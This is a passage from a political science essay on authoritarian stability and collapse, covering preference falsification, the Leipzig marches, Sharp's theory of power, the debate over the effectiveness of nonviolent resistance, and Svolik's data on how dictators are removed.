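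A hungry man may steal rice without a political motive, but Scott argued that the two motives can't be separated, since the thief feeds himself at the expense of the people he blames for his hunger. Still, the combines stayed and the women's boycott failed. Small acts of resistance can cost a government revenue without threatening its hold on office, so Scott may be right about what the villagers thought even though they acquiesced in every way that mattered to the rulers in Kuala Lumpur. The disagreement between Scott and Gaventa matters more if the pressure suddenly lifts. Scott's villagers already know what they want and could act at once, whereas the people in Gaventa's valley would first need time, and probably a few small victories, before they started making demands again.

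### Free access to uncensored news

If people were suppressing a strong interest in politics, they should take a safe chance to learn what their government hides. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in Beijing between 2015 and 2017 (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2018). They recruited 1,807 students at two universities, set aside 331 who already used software to get around China's internet censorship, and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups. One group of 313 students received such software free for 18 months. Another 650 received the software and four months of encouragement to read foreign news, 328 received only the encouragement, and 185 received neither.

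Only 55 per cent of the students who got just the software activated it, although it took less than a minute to set up. Of the students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service, 86 per cent activated it within a week. Students who got just the software and used it regularly spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news.

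The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about blocked news sites, which had no visible effect on reading. For the next two months, Chen and Yang paid students $2.50 for each correct answer to quiz questions they could look up on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had activated the software now spent a modest 5.6 minutes a week on the site. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and read more in weeks with a lot of censored news, such as when the Panama Papers came out. When the free subscription ended, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

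Their opinions also changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, their trust in the central government was 1.58 points, or about a fifth, lower than that of students who had not been reading foreign news. They expected the economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, compared with 6.8 per cent among the others, and were more likely to say that the political system needed fundamental change. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher, from a base of 21 per cent, but they were no more likely to take part in protests.

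Chen and Yang conclude that the students had avoided foreign news mainly because they underestimated its value. Yang told the American Economic Association in *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that students who grew up with a blocked internet may have little demand for what lies outside it. If so, censorship creates some of the indifference that makes it effective. Chen and Yang also argue that fear cannot have been the main obstacle, since $2.50 would not have overcome it. This is plausible for reading foreign news, which the authorities rarely punished, although the research quiz also gave nervous students an innocent excuse to read it. The argument applies much less to protest, where the risks were far greater.

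These were elite students with good prospects under the existing system, so other Chinese people might react differently. The comparison also left out the most curious students, because 22 per cent of participants at the higher-ranked university already had the software. Still, the experiment shows that indifference can be stable and shallow. When an encouraged student learned of a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In Chen and Yang's simulations, giving many more students free access barely spread such news, but also encouraging everyone eventually informed the whole student population.

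### When nobody defends the regime

Indifference is easy for a ruler to maintain, since he need not win people over or watch them closely, but it is less useful to him in a crisis. Malaysia's coalition lost power in May 2018, sixteen months after Pepinsky described the country as boring and tolerable. Voters were angry about a new consumption tax and the theft of billions of dollars from a state investment fund. They had put up with the coalition for six decades, but they needed only to vote to remove it, which is much easier for an indifferent person than revolting.

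Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew the Syrian government in an offensive that began on 27 November 2024. They took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December. Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow, ending more than fifty years of rule by his family. He had ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for soldiers a few days earlier, but many left their posts and changed into civilian clothes. No crowds came out in the capital to protect him, though official results had given him 95 per cent of the vote in 2021. Przeworski cites the political scientist Lisa Wedeen, who observed in the 1990s that because the Syrian government made people act "as if" they revered its leader, it could not tell how they really felt.

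Syria fits the claim that passive subjects make poor defenders, but it does not isolate the effect of indifference, because many Syrians hated or feared Assad after a civil war that had killed hundreds of thousands of people. Crowds celebrated when he left. Earlier in the war, pro-government militias, many of them drawn from his own Alawite minority, had fought hard for him, and Russia, Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah had sent help. By late 2024 Russia was tied down in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, and years of poverty had worn out Assad's own supporters. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to his fall, since soldiers who see that no help is coming have good reason to run even if they like their president. Some loyalists did take up arms on the coast in March 2025, three months after the government fell.

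Portugal gives a better test, because its dictatorship was the kind that Linz described. Pepinsky borrows the political scientist Philippe Schmitter's idea that elections there under António Salazar had an "anesthetic function", keeping people calm without letting them change anything. On 25 April 1974, junior officers tired of the colonial wars in Africa seized Lisbon in a day. The secret police shot four people dead, but civilians came into the streets to cheer the rebels, and almost nobody fought for a regime that had lasted four decades. By contrast, when part of the Turkish army attempted a coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appealed to the public by video call, and thousands of people went out to confront the soldiers, including followers willing to face tanks for him. Most of the army also stayed loyal, so the crowds may not have decided the outcome.

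Public passivity did not harm the regimes in Portugal and Syria until armed men moved against them. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, Przeworski argued that a regime begins to break down when some of its own members look for support outside the ruling group, and that most dictatorships too cohesive for this had fallen only in war. An indifferent public poses little threat to a united regime with a loyal army, but it won't defend the ruler once the army splits or stops fighting.

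## The view that people hide their opposition

Some of the Syrians who celebrated Assad's fall must have praised him in public for years while wanting him gone. Many scholars of autocracy think such people are common, and that a quiet country can therefore be much less stable than it looks.

The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known version of this view. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which is how she would vote in a secret ballot, from her public preference, the position she takes in front of others. When social or official pressure makes the two differ, she is falsifying her preference.

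### What it costs to lie

In Kuran's model, a citizen publicly sides with either the government or the opposition. She cares how other people will treat her. Each side rewards its own supporters, with jobs, safety or just company, and the rewards grow as the side gets bigger. She also cares about her integrity, because it is unpleasant to profess something she doesn't believe. Write *S* for the share of people she expects to be in open opposition. Write *x* for her private preference, from 0 if she agrees entirely with the government to 1 if she agrees entirely with the opposition. She joins the opposition when

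*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* is the social reward for belonging to the opposition, *f* is the social reward for belonging to the government's side, and *N* is the value of honesty, which is greatest when her public position matches her private one.

For example, suppose that belonging to a side is worth 10 points if everyone is on it and proportionally less if fewer people are, and that complete honesty is worth 6 points. A woman who entirely opposes the government will praise it until she expects 20 per cent of people to oppose it openly. A milder opponent, with an *x* of 0.7, will wait until she expects 38 per cent to do so. If complete honesty were worth 12 points to the first woman, she would speak out even if she were alone.

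Like Tullock, Kuran assumes that people ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is negligible. They can still have reason to join a revolt, because only those who take part get the rewards of honesty and company. But Tullock expects people to change sides as soon as the rewards favour it, whatever they believe, while Kuran expects them to hold out longer if changing sides would mean lying. Kuran thinks this explains why some supporters of the Shah of Iran stuck with him at great risk even after he had fallen.

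The Czech playwright Václav Havel described a similar trade-off in *The Power of the Powerless*, an essay from the late 1970s. A greengrocer puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He has no interest in what it says. His head office sent it, and he displays it because everyone does and because he fears the consequences of refusing. He might lose his post as manager and his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children might not get into university. Havel thought that the man would be embarrassed to display a sign saying he was afraid and obedient, and that the noble slogan lets him obey without admitting his fear to himself.

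Customers hardly notice the greengrocer's sign. Havel imagined a woman who walks past it and has hung a similar slogan in the corridor of her office. Each displays a slogan partly because the other does, and a shop window without one would stand out only because all the others have one. So the greengrocer is under pressure to conform, and by conforming he adds to the pressure on everyone else.

### A society of ten people

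A person's threshold is the share of people who must already be in open opposition before she will join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had used the idea to analyse riots. Granovetter (1978) reasoned that the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, and that people differ in how much safety they need before they take part. Kuran applied thresholds to the fall of Communism in *Now out of Never* (1991), where he imagined a society of ten people with these thresholds, in per cent:

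0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10 per cent. The next two people would join only if it reached 20 per cent, so neither they nor anyone else joins. The government appears to have the support of nine people in ten.

Now suppose that an official insults the second person and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. One person is already in opposition, so she joins, and opposition rises to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person to join, which raises it to 30 per cent, and then the fourth joins. People keep joining one at a time until opposition reaches 90 per cent. Only the last person, who would never join, still supports the government. The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46, so even a perfect survey of how ready people were to rebel would have shown almost no change.

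The result depends on how the thresholds are spaced. If the third person's threshold had been 30 per cent instead of 20, the same insult would have raised opposition only to 20 per cent. An outsider comparing the two societies beforehand would have found them almost identical. A country can also stay quiet when nearly everyone detests the government. If all ten people had a threshold of 10 per cent, each would openly oppose the government once one other person did, but nobody would go first.

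The example leaves out differences in influence. Kuran's 1989 model gives each person a weight, so that a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. The size of a crowd is also poor evidence of how many people had secretly opposed the regime. Someone with a threshold of 80 per cent may privately prefer the old government but join because it has become dangerous not to. After a revolution, preference falsification continues in the other direction, and people who changed sides at the last moment have good reason to claim they always opposed the old regime. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments repress and indoctrinate even their own followers partly because they remember how quickly their predecessors lost support.

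### Why rulers are surprised too

If people hide their opposition from their neighbours, they also hide it from the government. Kuran collected examples of rulers, spies and revolutionaries who misjudged the prospects of revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study concluded that the country was an island of stability. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the campaign against the Shah from exile, told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed the general strike in the capital as a hooligan movement and thought the strikers would probably have stayed at home in very cold weather.

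Kuran chose these revolutions because they were surprising, so they can't show how often revolutions surprise people. He accepted that some conflicts, such as long civil wars, develop slowly and in plain view. But even people who had everything to lose from a mistake failed to foresee the revolutions he chose. When the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans in early 1990 whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. The true share who expected it may be even lower, because people tend to remember having foreseen things that they didn't.

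A ruler with informers and private polls should know more than his subjects do about hidden opposition, but he can still misjudge it. In Communist Czechoslovakia, every issue of the official bulletin on public opinion warned researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances", according to a footnote in *Now out of Never*. This secrecy kept people from learning how many others agreed with them. The government may not have known either, since citizens have as much reason to lie to an official interviewer as to a neighbour. Secret police can count existing dissidents, but they have a much harder time finding out who would join them, and many people don't know whether they themselves would.

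*Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), Lisa Wedeen's study of Syria under Hafez al-Assad, poses a difficulty for Kuran. It describes a cult so extravagant that officials hailed Assad as the country's premier pharmacist. Wedeen argues that the regime did not need anyone to believe this. When people acted "as if" they revered him, they showed each other that the regime could make them say absurd things, and they became accomplices in the performance. In one of her stories, an officer ordered his soldiers to recount their dreams. Most described visions of the leader's face in the sky, but one answered with an obscenity and was beaten and thrown out of the army.

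Syrians also shared jokes about the cult, so many of them knew that their neighbours didn't believe in it either, yet they still obeyed. Shamaileh (2019), in *Never out of Now*, suggests how this fits with Kuran's theory. He argues that before the uprisings of 2011, people across the Arab world knew about each other's grievances but didn't know which of their fellow citizens would risk acting on them. If he is right, publishing an honest opinion poll would not be enough to start a revolution, because people also need to learn what others will do.

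### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, are the best-known case of an opposition growing in this way. They began with weekly prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church, which gave people a fixed time and place to gather without anyone having to organise a meeting. Turnout estimates are rough, and those for the later marches differ by 100,000 or more.

| Monday | Approximate turnout | What had happened shortly before |
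|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,000 | Western reporters had come for the trade fair |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 | Hungary had opened its border to the West, and police had arrested protesters on the two previous Mondays |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 | Thousands of refugees had left for the West through the embassy in Prague |
| 9 October | 70,000 | Police had beaten protesters in several cities around the state's fortieth anniversary |
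| 16 October | 120,000 | Police had let the previous march go ahead |
| 23 October | 250,000 | The Party had removed its leader, Erich Honecker |
| 30 October | 300,000 | The government had announced an amnesty for demonstrators and refugees |
| 6 November | 400,000 | Hundreds of thousands had rallied in East Berlin |

The government opened the Berlin Wall three days after the last of these marches.

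People in Leipzig could see each Monday's crowd before deciding whether to go the next week, much as in Kuran's example. The growth in turnout up to 9 October is better evidence for his theory than the growth afterwards. Turnout rose from about 1,000 to 70,000 in those weeks even though the danger was not falling, and many people feared that the march on the 9th would end in a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. Joining became much safer once the police had let that march pass, so the later growth may have been due as much to the government's retreat as to the size of the crowds.

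The political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained the same marches differently in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994). In her account, turnout matters mainly as evidence about the regime. Each citizen has some experience of how bad the government is, but doesn't know whether her experience is typical. She learns little from a march by a few known dissidents, because they would protest under almost any government. If more moderate people march than she expected, she concludes that the regime is worse than she had thought, and she may join the next march. Some of Lohmann's marchers therefore formed or strengthened their opposition as they watched earlier marches, and had not been hiding it before.

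Private opinion was changing. Surveys by a youth research institute in Leipzig found that young East Germans' attachment to the state dropped sharply in the late 1980s. The marches probably brought together people who had hated the regime for decades and others who had recently lost faith in it, but crowd counts don't show how many belonged to each group.

Neither account does much to explain why the authorities let the crowds grow. Slantchev and Matush (2016), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, point out that some specialists were forecasting popular upheaval in Eastern Europe by the mid-1980s. These specialists wrongly assumed that Communist governments would respond with violence, as they had in 1953, 1956, 1968 and 1981. A small crowd can grow only if it isn't dispersed, and East German police dispersed demonstrators when ordered to. Slantchev and Matush therefore think that the rulers' decision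 not to order more repression is what needs explaining.

Their own explanation is that repression also keeps the ruler's supporters at home. Supporters expect the regime to survive without their help, so they have less reason than its opponents to take risks. A ruler who cannot repress hard enough to deter most of his opponents may do better to allow open protest and hope that it alarms his supporters into coming out to defend him. This is an ingenious account of why a strong ruler might repress less, but it fits Leipzig poorly, since few supporters came out. The size of the crowd there also limited what the police could do. By 9 October, hidden opposition had produced a march of 70,000 people, which officers could probably have stopped only by shooting.

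### Whether the theory predicts anything

A common complaint about Kuran's theory is that it can explain any outcome afterwards but can't predict it. If a revolution happens, the explanation is that people's thresholds for joining a protest were close together, and if it doesn't, that there was a gap between them. Nobody can check this in advance, because thresholds can't be observed beforehand. Survey experiments can estimate how many people conceal their views, but not how large a crowd each of them would need to see before joining.

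It is also unclear whose open opposition affects a person's decision to join in. In *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us* (2012), the writer Tom Slee complains that popular commentary on the Arab Spring left out important parts of Granovetter's model. He says a person's decision should depend more on people she knows than on strangers in a distant city. The greengrocer sees that the butcher across the road has taken down his sign, not that 20 per cent of the country is in opposition.

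Kuran replies that his theory predicts this unpredictability. He wrote in *Now out of Never* that revolutions would inevitably keep surprising the world, and he repeated the claim in the title of a later paper, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). There is good reason to expect this, because if the signs of a coming revolution were plain, the ruler could see them too and would arrest the organisers or buy them off.

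Revolutions have continued to surprise people, most obviously in 2011, but this is weak support for the theory, because they would be just as surprising if they depended on chance events or on secret quarrels within the army. Kuran made a riskier claim in 1998, in a passage that Shamaileh quotes. He wrote that a popular movement that toppled one Arab autocracy might encourage hidden dissidents in others and cause "a domino effect". At the time, most specialists were trying to explain why Arab autocracies were so durable. Thirteen years later, protesters overthrew the president of Tunisia, and large protests followed in Egypt, Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria. Kuran had given no date and named no country, but he had described how an uprising would spread.

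### When a neighbour's revolution makes people more cautious

Other Arab countries stayed fairly quiet in 2011. In Sudan, people became less critical of their government, the opposite of what one would expect from Kuran's model. Shamaileh found this because the Arab Barometer happened to survey people there twice, between 12 and 30 December 2010 and between 24 March and 23 April 2011. The presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell from power between the two surveys.

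The two groups of respondents differed in age, sex, income and how many lived in the countryside, so Shamaileh matched similar people across them, which reduced the sample from 505 to 318. The share who rated the government's performance negatively fell from 40 per cent before the revolutions to 14 per cent afterwards. Average satisfaction with the government, on a scale from 0 to 9, rose from 3.5 to 5.1. He also combined four questions, on performance, trust, corruption and whether the government did all it could for citizens, into a scale of criticism from 0 to 4, on which scores fell by 0.74 points.

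Shamaileh attributes the change to Sudan's long civil war, which had ended only in 2005. Suppose a man wants gradual reform, but prefers the present government to a revolution that might bring back the war. While revolution seems remote, he can safely complain, and may even exaggerate his complaints to push for reform. Once the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt show that ordinary people will protest, his complaints could help start the revolution he fears, so he tones them down. Kuran's model doesn't allow for this response, because in it news that others are ready to protest can only draw people towards the opposition.

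Sudanese people might instead have become more afraid of the police. Shamaileh reasoned that frightened people would know the safe answer to a question about the government but not to one about democracy, which the government claimed to support, so more of them would skip the democracy question. This didn't happen in Sudan, where people also became more willing to answer questions about the government. In Saudi Arabia, which was cracking down on protest, people became about 36 per cent more likely to skip the democracy question. Sudanese respondents were also about as likely as before to want to emigrate, which suggests they didn't think life had improved. In Lebanon, where people could speak more freely, criticism of the government hardly changed.

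The result is suggestive, but the drop in criticism is better established than the explanation for it. South Sudan held its referendum on independence between the two rounds of interviews, and President Omar al-Bashir promised not to stand again, so people may have had other reasons to think better of him. Interviewers did not ask people whether they expected others to join a protest, so Shamaileh used trust in strangers, trust in civil society and a feeling of safety in the neighbourhood as substitutes. A person who is happier with the government might well feel safer too. The second round in Sudan covered only people without secondary education, and Shamaileh warns against treating the size of the effect as representative of the country.

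In 2019 mass protests brought down al-Bashir in Sudan and the president of Algeria, which had also stayed quiet in 2011 after a civil war. Shamaileh suggests that the memory of war had faded and that many young adults could barely remember it. If so, fear of disorder protects a ruler only for a limited time, and new generations may weigh the risks differently.

### Bangladesh in 2024

In June 2024, after Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh for fifteen years, a court restored a rule reserving 30 per cent of government jobs for descendants of those who fought in the 1971 war of independence. Students began protesting on 1 July, at first asking only for a change to the quota. In mid-July, members of the ruling party's student wing attacked them and police shot many protesters dead. On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the quota to 5 per cent, which gave the students most of what they wanted. But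 the protests resumed and grew, and by early August protesters were demanding that Hasina resign. On 5 August huge crowds marched on the capital, the army declined to stop them, and she fled to India. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died.

Some evidence suggests that Bangladeshis hid their opposition to Sheikh Hasina. In a 2023 poll by the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy, 70 per cent approved of her performance as prime minister, although 53 per cent thought the country was heading in the wrong direction. Some respondents may have answered honestly about the country but thought it unsafe to criticise her. Few people came out to defend her a year later. But much of the opposition had never been hidden. The main opposition party held large rallies in 2022 and 2023 and boycotted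 the election of January 2024, in which most voters stayed at home.

The killings in July seem to explain the uprising better than long-concealed hatred does. They explain why it happened when it did, why its demands changed, and why it outlasted the dispute over quotas. In Kuran's model, shootings should keep people at home by making it more dangerous to join. In Bangladesh they seem to have made many people so angry that they could no longer bear to keep quiet. Earlier discontent probably matters more for explaining why parents, workers and opposition supporters joined the students so quickly. Some may have been waiting years for a large enough crowd, while others may have supported Hasina until the police opened fire.

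## Whose cooperation a ruler needs

Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh after huge crowds marched on the capital and the army declined to stop them. Her fall fits two accounts of what rulers depend on. In the first, a ruler needs the obedience of ordinary people and falls once enough of them withdraw it, so their acquiescence keeps him in power whatever their reasons for it. In the second, he needs only the soldiers, officials and senior politicians around him, and while they stay loyal he might survive even if the public stopped acquiescing.

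### Power as obedience

Étienne de la Boétie wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* as a law student in the early 1550s. He asked how whole nations could suffer under a tyrant who has only the power they give him, and concluded that they didn't need to fight the tyrant, because he would fall if they stopped serving him.

Mohandas Gandhi made a similar argument about British India. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), he told Indians that they had given India to the English rather than had it taken from them. About a thousand senior officials could govern some 300 million people only because Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers did most of the work. From 1920 Gandhi asked Indians to leave government posts, schools and courts, but British rule lasted until 1947. By then the Second World War had drained Britain's finances and Indian sailors had mutinied, so his campaigns were only one of several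 causes of its end.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). In excerpts that the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) published, he starts from the observation that a ruler has no more power in his own body and mind than anyone else. His power to rule must therefore come from other people. Sharp, in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, traces it to some or all of these sources:

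- authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command (close to what legitimacy means here)
- human resources, or how many people obey and help him, and how they are organised
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared faith
- material resources, such as property, natural resources and money
- sanctions, the punishments he can use against people who disobey

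Sharp argued that all six depend on obedience. Even punishment does, because police and jailers have to carry it out, and because a threat works only on people who would rather obey than be punished. The bookkeeper at the bus depot may keep quiet only because she fears for her job, but in Sharp's theory she still gives the government her skills every working day, and she could stop. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, the social scientist Brian Martin calls this a consent theory of power, but it does not require consent in the strict sense, since frightened or indifferent people cooperate too.

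If one bookkeeper stays at home, the only effect is that she loses her job. Sharp therefore stressed the importance of independent groups such as unions, churches and professional bodies, through which people can refuse together. He called these groups "loci of power". If a ruler breaks them up, each of his subjects has to resist him alone.

Sharp's theory explains the defeat of the Kapp Putsch in Germany well. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army would not fight them, and the elected government fled. But workers across the country went on strike, many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp couldn't govern with soldiers alone, and he gave up after four days. The putsch was unusually easy to defeat this way, though, because Kapp had no time to build an administration and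 officials still had a lawful government to obey.

Martin objects that Sharp's division of society into a ruler and his subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism, bureaucracy and patriarchy. A middle manager or a policeman obeys some people and commands others, so he may lose from a change of government even if he dislikes the ruler. Even if all of a ruler's power comes from other people, he may need some people's cooperation more than others'. A government that lives on oil revenue needs engineers and guards at the wells much more than it needs farmers.

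### The record of mass campaigns

The best-known evidence for Sharp's view comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011) compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Their data set, NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), contains 323 campaigns. Nearly all aimed to remove a regime, expel a foreign occupier or secede, which researchers call maximalist goals. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its full stated goal, normally within a year of its peak, and its own actions had a discernible effect on the outcome.

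They first published their main result in 2008. Nonviolent campaigns had succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent (Common Dreams, 2008). Chenoweth gave similar rates in Diplomatic Courier, of about 50 and 25 per cent, using data up to 2015.

Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mainly by participation. An armed group needs people who are fit, willing to kill and able to go into hiding, whereas grandparents and shopkeepers can join a boycott. Larger and more varied campaigns can disrupt more of the economy and survive more arrests. They are also more likely to win over the regime's supporters, including members of the armed forces.

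After finishing the book, Chenoweth looked at how large the successful campaigns had been. In Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth recalled telling a TEDx audience in 2013 that success was guaranteed if 3.5 per cent of the population took part. Activists in the United States adopted the figure as a target, which is about 12 million people there. The largest of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump drew a claimed 8 million people in March 2026, according to The Connector's *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance*.

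Chenoweth (2024) has since qualified the claim in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describing the figure as a summary of past campaigns, based on participation at the peak event, and warning that reaching it does not guarantee success. Bahrain's 2011–2014 movement failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent. Hong Kong is a further problem for the rule. Even by the police count, 338,000 people marched there on 16 June 2019, about 4.5 per cent of the city's population. The government withdrew the extradition bill, but Beijing imposed a harsh security law a year later. The marchers were a tiny share of China's population, and the Party did not need their cooperation to govern the rest of the country.

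A large crowd can be a result of a movement's success as well as a cause of it. Many people join only once the regime is visibly losing, as some of the later marchers in Leipzig probably did after the police let one march pass. A movement that brought out the same number of people against a confident government might do much worse.

Nonviolent campaigns have recently become less successful. In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" (2020), Chenoweth reported that their success rate had reached 65 per cent in the 1990s but had been below 34 per cent since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns had also shrunk, from an average peak of 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90 per cent of movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The two figures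 evidently cover different sets of campaigns or years, but both imply success rates far below the historical average. The public version of the NAVCO dataset stops in 2019, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* gives no release date for a version that runs to 2021.

Nobody has established why success rates fell. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth attributed the decline to smaller campaigns, violence at the fringes, and a reliance on marches at the expense of strikes and other less visible work. Governments have probably also learned from one another how to contain protest. Maksimovic (2026), in *Does nonviolent action still work?*, argues that the failures reflect an "innovation gap" rather than an outdated method. That article comes from the Albert Einstein Institution, which Sharp founded to promote nonviolent struggle. A less hopeful possibility is that some rulers now need less from the people protesting.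 Chenoweth, who is writing a book about the decline, still calls it puzzling in *About*.

### Whether nonviolence caused the successes

The difference in success rates does not by itself show that nonviolence works better, because people may choose nonviolent methods where they already have a good chance of success. Suppose that 100 movements face weak governments and have a 70 per cent chance of success whatever method they use, while another 100 face strong governments and have a 20 per cent chance. If 80 of the first group but only 20 of the second choose nonviolence, nonviolent movements will succeed 60 per cent of the time and violent ones 30 per cent, even though the method does not affect any movement's chances.

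Chenoweth and Stephan tried to rule this out with statistical models that control for features of the country and the campaign. Dworschak (2023) reran the models in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* and obtained the same estimates, but drew a different conclusion. The fullest model covers only 134 of the 323 campaigns and gives nonviolence a coefficient of 0.43, with a standard error of 0.68. This estimate implies that nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4, a serious handicap, to almost 6. In their book, Chenoweth and Stephan nevertheless marked the estimate with the stars that indicate strong statistical significance, explaining in a footnote that nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when taken together.

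Nonviolence and campaign size should arguably be considered together. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, comparing only campaigns of equal size removes much of the benefit that the comparison is supposed to measure. But some campaigns are large because the government is already weak or hated, and ignoring size may lead researchers to wrongly attribute their success to nonviolence. The data don't show how much of a campaign's size came from its methods.

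Dworschak also worries that failed nonviolent campaigns may be missing from the data. A failed guerrilla war leaves bodies and newspaper reports, whereas the police may break up a peaceful movement before anyone abroad hears of it. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 South American campaigns that he thought belonged in the data set. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that some cases were missing but replied that Lehoucq might have used different criteria for inclusion. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single nonviolent failure was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. That result was already weak, since one of the two main models had only barely passed a lenient test of significance and the other had not passed.

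Chenoweth and Stephan had run their own test for failed nonviolent campaigns missing from the data. They assumed that the number missing was equal to half the number of violent campaigns, and found that violent campaigns were still no more successful than nonviolent ones. But the test compared simple success rates, without controlling for other factors.

The dispute has intensified this year. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) argue that the book misreported some results and that others change when the models are altered in small, reasonable ways. They also reject its use of instrumental variables, a technique that needs a factor that affects whether a campaign wins only by affecting whether it is violent. They stress that they have not shown that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April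 2026, and in August they posted a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. In an earlier defence, Chenoweth and Stephan (2016) pointed out that there is no good systematic evidence that violence would have succeeded where nonviolence failed.

Crabtree and Holbein's criticism is strong on the comparison with violence. But to understand what rulers depend on, it matters more that many mass campaigns have succeeded without an army of their own, and that about a third failed even in the 1990s. Ordinary people can bring down a ruler by refusing to cooperate, but rulers have often survived such refusals.

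### The people inside the palace

La Boétie gave a second account of tyranny later in the same essay. He wrote that four or five people keep the country in bondage for the tyrant. Under them are 600 who profit, and under the 600 are 6,000 whom they put in charge of provinces and finances. Everyone in this chain gains something from tyranny, but the same people also endanger the tyrant. His archers keep poor and unarmed men out of the palace, but not well-armed plotters, and La Boétie claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than escaped danger with their guards' help.

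In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He left out those who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could clearly establish how 303 of the 316 lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
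|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Someone assassinated him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Insiders therefore account for about two thirds of these forced exits, and the public for about a fifth. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His examples include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's removal of his predecessor in Tunisia in 1987.

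These figures are good evidence that a dictator should fear his colleagues, but weaker evidence that the public doesn't matter. They cover leaders rather than regimes, and Soviet citizens lived under the same one-party rule after Khrushchev fell. They also leave out uprisings that the secret police prevented. And some events fit two rows of the table. In Sudan in 2019, soldiers arrested Omar al-Bashir after months of mass protest. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit joined young protesters, the president fled, and the unit's colonel took his place. Both events could count as coups, but probably neither would have happened without the crowds.

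Svolik thinks a dictator has to solve two problems, controlling the population and sharing power with his allies. The second is hard because no court can enforce a bargain between the dictator and his allies. They can deter him from taking more than his agreed share only by threatening to overthrow him. They are often unsure whether they would succeed, so he may get away with a series of small power grabs until they can no longer threaten him. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi all reached that point. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam, and an uprising brought down Qaddafi. Once a dictator has subdued his allies, the danger from the public may therefore grow relative to the danger from insiders.

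### Why a small coalition stays loyal

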